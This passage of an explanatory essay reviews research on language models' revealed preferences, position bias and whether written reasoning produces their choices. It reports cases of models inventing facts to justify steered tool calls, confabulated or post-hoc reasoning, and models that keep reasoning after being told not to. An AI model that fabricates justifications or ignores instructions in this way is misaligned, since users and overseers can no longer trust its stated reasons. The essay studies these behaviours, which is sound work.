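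Another possible explanation for the preference for leisure is that the models were choosing polished prose. AI systems helped to write the leisure questions, people wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other features correlated with their labels could explain their results. They also argue that developers did not deliberately train many of these preferences, but without testing models from before that training, they can't say where the preferences came from.

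### Risk and the order of the options

A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, by giving every possibility a score and converting the scores into probabilities. The conversion is exactly the logit formula, with the scores as utilities and a setting called temperature as the amount of noise. If a model has to answer with "A" or "B" alone, its scores for the two letters are therefore utilities that reproduce its choice probabilities. For models whose inner workings are public, a modeller can read these scores directly instead of inferring them from choices, as they would have to with people. This makes such models a good case for Guala's slogan "engineering for robots".

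The match between scores and utilities holds however the scores come about, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested for these in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* by having 12 models choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and they fitted the following utility to the choices:

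V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose these two models choose between a safe portfolio with a return of 8 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with a return of 14 and a standard deviation of 30. For Qwen, the safe portfolio is worth 8 − 0.0031 × 164 = 7.5 and the risky one 14 − 0.0031 × 1,096 = 10.6. For Ministral, they are worth 6.1 and 1.5. A customer's portfolio could therefore depend on which model gave the advice.

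The models' choices were also less certain than these figures suggest. Buchanan and Foster fitted a second number for how strongly each model's scores respond to utility. With this number included, Qwen would take the risky portfolio about 72 per cent of the time, and Ministral would take the safe one only about 61 per cent.

The models did well on tests of how they ranked the portfolios. They always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1. But they did badly when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, a model should be equally likely to answer "A" or "B", which would earn a score of 1, yet nine of the 12 scored below 0.1. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse should not have changed the odds between the first two, but it usually did, and scores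 on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The logit formula keeps those odds constant only if the values a model assigns to the first two options stay the same. Adding an option changes the text a language model reads, which can change those values.

Buchanan and Foster note that a bias between identical portfolios does no harm, since the customer gets the same thing either way. The bias can matter a great deal when the portfolios differ. Suppose a model adds 3 to the score of whichever option is labelled "A", and scores the content of portfolio X 1 point higher than that of portfolio Y. If X is "A", its lead is 3 + 1 = 4 and the model chooses it 98 per cent of the time. If Y is "A", its lead is 3 − 1 = 2 and the model chooses it 88 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster correct for position by taking half the difference between the two leads, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which implies a 73 per cent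 chance of choosing X. This isolates the effect of the portfolios' content, but it doesn't describe what the model would do in either order. A customer who asked only once would probably get whichever portfolio was listed as "A".

They also showed that their method can recover a preference known in advance. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, then estimated β from new menus and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. So developers can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, at least for this kind of question. The new menus had the same format as those in training, so the test doesn't show whether the models would be equally cautious when, say, advising someone about insurance. The models also made all these choices by giving a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

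### Comparing reported preferences with decisions

One could ask a model what it is trying to achieve instead of fitting a utility function to its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They gave four models descriptions of patients, and the models had to say whether each patient had a certain illness or defer the decision. The right choice depends on how likely the illness is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for saying that the patient is ill and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for saying that the patient is well, so deferring is best.

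In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model for the probability of illness. They estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions, asked the model to state these costs, and counted how many decisions each set of costs matched.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
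| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to estimate them. But the fit adjusts only two ratios, so this advantage can hardly explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 Minimal. The aims these models report are a poor guide to their decisions.

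The last column is more troubling for a utility model. The prompt now included the probability that the model itself had given earlier, so it added no new information about the patient. The model's decisions became more consistent, but they also implied different costs. Models had often deferred before, and now behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. In Mira's table, news about the start-up changed a probability but not the utilities, whereas for these models, just stating a probability in the prompt also changed the apparent utilities.

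Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, though sometimes too little or too far, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. So a developer who specifies costs in a prompt should check that the resulting decisions reflect them.

### When an AI system misreads the menu

So far the modeller has assumed that the AI system knows what it is choosing from. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop this assumption. In their example, someone asks an AI system for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets a paper from a political science journal. The system may have chosen the best of the papers it took to be economics.

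In Kops and Tsakas's model, the system reads a menu S as another menu I(S) and recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). They assume only that if every option in S is also in T, every option in I(S) is also in I(T). This is enough to make the model testable. Suppose the system recommends x from S and a different option y from a larger menu T that contains S. Then x is in I(T) as well as I(S), so the system must rank y above x. If another such pair of menus implies that it ranks x above y, the model is false. Kops and Tsakas prove that a system's recommendations fit the model if and only if the rankings inferred in this way never form a cycle of any length.

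Passing the test may reveal very little about what the system prefers. If it recommends x whatever we ask, it passes, but it might be treating every menu as if it contained only x, in which case its recommendations fit any ranking. A user who happened to like x best would be satisfied with every answer but would have no reason to think that the system shared her preferences.

Kops and Tsakas show that a modeller can recover the ranking under a stronger assumption, that I(S) is contained in I(T) only when S is contained in T. The modeller can then find out how the system reads each option by offering that option alone. But a shared ranking doesn't guarantee good advice. In a version of one of their examples, a traveller and her AI system both prefer morning flights to noon flights, and noon flights to evening flights. However, the system reads "morning" as noon, "noon" as evening and "evening"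 as morning. When asked to choose between a morning and a noon flight, it therefore compares noon with evening and recommends noon. If the choice is between noon and evening, it recommends a morning flight, which isn't on offer.

A modeller who assumed the system had read the menu correctly would conclude that it preferred noon flights to morning ones. Kops and Tsakas have not tested how often real systems misread menus this way, but their model shows why a record of recommendations may not be enough to check whether an AI system's preferences match its user's.

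### Whether a model's judgements about a person are consistent

People also use language models to estimate what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models how much the person would pay for an item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change for the person to like two offers equally.

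If a model's answers reflect a single utility function, they should be consistent with each other. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and the rooms cost $180 and $220. The first room would leave her $20 better off and the second $40, so the model should also estimate that a $20 rise in the second room's price would make her indifferent between them.

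For all six models, Ford and colleagues rejected the claim that one utility function could reproduce the average answers. The best-fitting function still had a typical error of 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

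This doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because they were guessing someone else's. The people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment were also inconsistent, since their choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent than the people whose preferences they were estimating.

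### Testing for a stable preference

If fitted utilities predict 94 per cent of held-out choices, a modeller can use them to predict the same model's choices between similar outcomes when it is asked in the same way. That is useful if the model will answer such questions, for example when recommending policies. But this accuracy isn't enough to conclude that the model has a motive, or to predict how it will behave when nobody offers it a choice.

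To test whether the utilities hold across formats, the modeller would have to fit them in one format and use them, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. He could start by reversing the order of the options, rewording them, and allowing the model to answer that it has no preference. He could then check whether the same utilities predict which tasks the model takes on, what it advises people to do and what it does when left alone. In a test of effort like Zhou and Ackerman's, he should also check whether the model believes that good work will bring about the outcome.

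A preference could be real and still fail some of these tests. For example, people who support a charity don't necessarily do their jobs better when their employer promises to donate to it. But if modellers have to fit new utilities for every format, they have described each kind of answer separately, not found evidence of one preference behind them all.

Wang and colleagues' experiment already provides a small test across formats. When they let models write about anything, 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative in tone, and the same models later chose questions that called for that kind of writing. The two results support each other, although the leisure questions came from the models' free writing. When the researchers gave the models free time with a web browser and a computer to program, the models resembled one another less closely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical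 patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A ranking fitted to the kinds of question the models like to answer would probably not have predicted these differences.

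## Testing whether written reasoning produces a language model's choice

In the portfolio experiment, models chose by giving a single letter, but many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. We can't tell just by reading this text whether the reasoning produced the choice, just as Mira's modeller couldn't tell from her diary if she kept one. The text looks like deliberation, because the model compares the options, raises an objection, and sometimes changes its mind before announcing a choice. But the model could have settled on an option first and then written reasons for it.

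With a language model, researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for every word it reads or writes. They have four main tests:

- Predict the choice from the activations before the model starts to reason in writing.
- Change the activations and see whether the choice changes.
- Cut the text short, remove it or replace it, and see what the model then chooses.
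- Have the model write more or less, and compare its choices.

### Predicting and steering a tool call

An AI system with access to tools, such as a weather service, has to decide whether to use one or reply directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They recorded the activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a *linear probe* to predict from them whether the model would use a tool. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts a tool call if the total is high enough.

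The usual score for a probe is the chance that it rates a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across two models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.9 in the fourth. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and then recovered. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

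A leaning that a probe can detect might still have no effect on the choice. To test this, the researchers subtracted the average activations before direct replies from the average before tool calls. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations, which is called *steering*. A positive multiple should push the model towards using a tool, and a negative one away from it. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The strongest steering had these effects on 100 new cases in each direction:

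| Model | Benchmark | Stopped using a tool | Started using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to produce the effect.

The models often wrote justifications for their new decisions. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "baby Shark" and its only tool was a volume control, it normally replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes, and on When2Call they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had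 invented facts or intentions to support the call. In the other five, they judged that it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it for a weak reason.

However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, the strongest steering made it start using a tool in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. We would not expect such a large difference if the reasoning only commented on a decision already made. But steering also acts on more words when the model writes a longer text, so this comparison is inconclusive too. A clearer test would steer the model only before it starts to write.

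In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered small models towards wrong answers and found two kinds of bad reasoning. In *confabulation*, the model invents a premise that supports the answer, as when one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. Non-entailment suggests that steering can change an answer without the written argument producing the change. But Cox and colleagues also steered the words of the answer, and they accept that this may explain part of the effect.

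### Deciding whether to refuse

Developers often hope that reasoning first will help a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four models of moderate size: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the activations at the first word of reasoning predicted refusals with scores of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the word itself did little better than guessing.

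They then had each model reason about a request eight times, cut each text at various points, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a share q of these are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the decision still is, from 0 when the responses all agree to 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the text, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a refusal rate of 95 per cent would give 0.19. Most decisions therefore seem to be settled early, but that first fifth is also written reasoning, and the model may have made its decision there.

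For 70 to 97 per cent of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request, the model's usual response was the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed the usual response to the rest, but it did not make any of the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It made three models more likely to comply in general and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text turned from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. They found such a turn in 15 to 34 per cent of the texts. To measure its effect, they sampled 100 responses from the text before the turn and 100 from the text after it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of turns had no statistically clear effect, in many cases because the model was already almost certain to respond one way. Turns with a clear effect moved the responses in the direction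 a reader would expect 87 to 98 per cent of the time, so the text can influence these decisions, though it rarely does.

This isn't necessarily a fault. Ri and colleagues point out that some requests are clear enough for a model to respond correctly without deliberating. The more worrying result is that reasoning didn't improve the decisions it changed.

### Questions that need working out

The evidence is different for questions that take several steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the text, they compared what a probe could predict with what another language model could infer by reading the text so far.

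On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probe could usually predict the answer from the start, while the reader could predict it only after seeing more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved along with the reader. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figures were closer together, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its activations may have revealed the answer before its text did on some of the harder questions too.

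When DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the model's answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the model wrote anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, however, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At the 38th step the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

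On MMLU, reconsiderations and sudden realisations like this one were about twice as common per step when the probe had not been confident throughout than when it had. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that these shifts are usually genuine. But the probe's prediction did not consistently change before or after the text did, so we can't tell in general whether writing a reconsideration changes the model's leaning or describes a change that has already happened.

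Cox and colleagues found a similar contrast within single models. On a logical deduction task, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, and a probe used before the reasoning scored 0.878. When the same model had to spot anachronisms in statements about history, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent, and the probe scored 0.999. Across tasks, probes generally scored lower where reasoning raised accuracy more.

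Removing a model's written reasoning can also change fewer answers than replacing it with misleading reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the five models they tested changed at most 20 per cent of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they supplied misleading reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half its answers. A model may therefore not need written reasoning to reach an answer, but may still change that answer when given reasoning that contradicts it.

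### Longer reasoning and biased judgements

Arithmetic and logic problems have right answers, so researchers can see whether reasoning helps. For a judgement more like Mira's, they can test whether reasoning makes the choice less sensitive to something that shouldn't matter. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models two versions of each of 30 management decisions. The versions differed only in a feature known to bias people, such as an irrelevant number (an *anchor*) or a description in terms of gains rather than losses. The bias score was the shift in the average answer divided by the range of the scale, and it was positive if the answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers usually do.

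To vary how much the models reasoned, Kraishan set limits on their reasoning and recorded how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they actually used:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude clearly reasoned more as the limit rose. GPT-5.1 used the same amount of reasoning at every limit above zero, and the other two models often exceeded the lowest limit. An experimenter who recorded only the limits would have compared nearly equal amounts of reasoning without knowing it.

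Kraishan therefore analysed how many tokens the models used. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned more. Reasoning models were on average 0.031 more biased than similar models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering lowered this score by 0.015 on average. The score fell on all five anchoring questions, but five are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

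These results count against the idea that longer reasoning corrects biases, at least up to the few thousand tokens these models used. The text may still affect the choice. For example, a model could start its reasoning from the irrelevant number, and the text would then carry the bias into the answer.

### Reasoning about portfolios

Buchanan and Foster also had four of their models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. *Position bias*, the amount added to the score of whichever portfolio is labelled "A", became larger in three models and changed direction in the fourth. This may be surprising, since a model that compares returns and risks has less reason to rely on the labels. The last two columns show the bias as the chance of choosing "A" when the portfolios are equally good.

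| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | Chance of "A" without | Chance of "A" with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, but this greater decisiveness doesn't explain the larger biases. When we divide each bias by the model's sensitivity to utility, the size of the bias still grows with reasoning in all four models. For Llama, the label "A" affected choices as much as about 4.5 units of utility without reasoning and 14.4 with it, where a unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return.

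The evidence for a change of direction in Qwen3 8B is weaker. Even without reasoning, its bias averaged about −1 when Buchanan and Foster drew the portfolios at random, so the direction of the bias already depended on which portfolios they used. Reasoning also reduced risk aversion in Llama and Ministral but increased it in Gemma and Qwen. A utility function fitted to a model's immediate answers may therefore mispredict the model's choices after reasoning.

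Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models may have been rationalising a preference based on a portfolio's position, or that an early sentence may have committed them to one portfolio. In the second case, the text would help produce the choice but make it worse. Their test can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by starting the text with a sentence in favour of "B" and counting how often the model still chose "A".

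### Models that reason when told not to

Several of these experiments compare choices with and without reasoning, which works only if models stop reasoning when researchers ask them to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models keep reasoning. When the researchers gave 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download) school mathematics questions and told them not to show any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers still ran past 16 tokens. The main experiment asked for the final answer without working. In a sample of its long answers, 44 to 68 per cent contained a reasoning step, depending on the benchmark.

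To prevent this, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model whose reasoning mode they had switched off, written reasoning improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 16.0 percentage points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over answers for which they had only asked it not to show working. Someone who saw just the 2.7-point figure might conclude that the model hardly needed to reason in writing.

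The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that a model's answers can depend on the text it writes. When the 29 models answered competition questions at length despite the instruction, 38.0 per cent of their answers were correct. They got only 17.7 per cent of the same questions right when the researchers forced an immediate answer, and 46.9 per cent when the researchers asked for reasoning.

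In the studies of refusals and bias, if a model reasons in its visible reply after researchers switch off its separate reasoning stage, the comparison will understate the effect of written reasoning. Kraishan's count of reasoning tokens would also miss this visible reasoning. The problem is likely to grow, because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers, according to Ariel and colleagues.

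### What an early leaning shows

A probe can predict a choice without detecting a decision. Anyone who knew in the first week that Mira worried about money might have predicted that she would sign with the museum, but she could still have reached that choice by deliberating. The probes in Cox and colleagues' experiment seem to have detected general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than the answers. Similarly, a probe that predicts refusals may partly detect how dangerous a request looks, which the model could then use in its reasoning.

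Even a real leaning may be only the starting point of deliberation. DeepSeek-R1 leaned strongly towards the wrong answer about Python and then corrected it in writing. Text that usually confirms a leaning could also have what Pettit calls virtual control, if the model would have changed its choice had it found a good reason to. The results on anachronisms partly fit this description, because the models kept most of their answers without any text but often changed them when the text contradicted them. But the text in that test was misleading, so to show that good reasons control the choice, researchers would also have to insert sound objections and check that these change it more often than bad ones do.

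The written steps seem to matter most when a model has to work something out, as in competition mathematics, logical deduction and hard science questions. Models more often settle a choice early when they can recognise or recall what they need, as with many tool calls, refusals and questions of fact. How early a model settles its choice probably depends on the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues found that on the same MMLU questions, probes could predict the answers of the full DeepSeek-R1 earlier than those of its smaller versions, which suggests that a large model may recall answers that a small one has to work out.

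The steering results come from still smaller models, with at most nine billion parameters. When Cox and colleagues tried steering on a reasoning model, they could partly predict its answers but rarely change them. None of the probing experiments covered the leading closed models, because probing requires access to a model's activations.

Mira's choice is harder to classify. She had to decide how much security mattered to her compared with ambition, which didn't require a difficult calculation or recalling a fact. The portfolio and management questions come closest to this, but the researchers did not probe for a leaning before the reasoning began. They showed that more reasoning doesn't reliably make such choices less biased, but not how often reasoning produces such choices.
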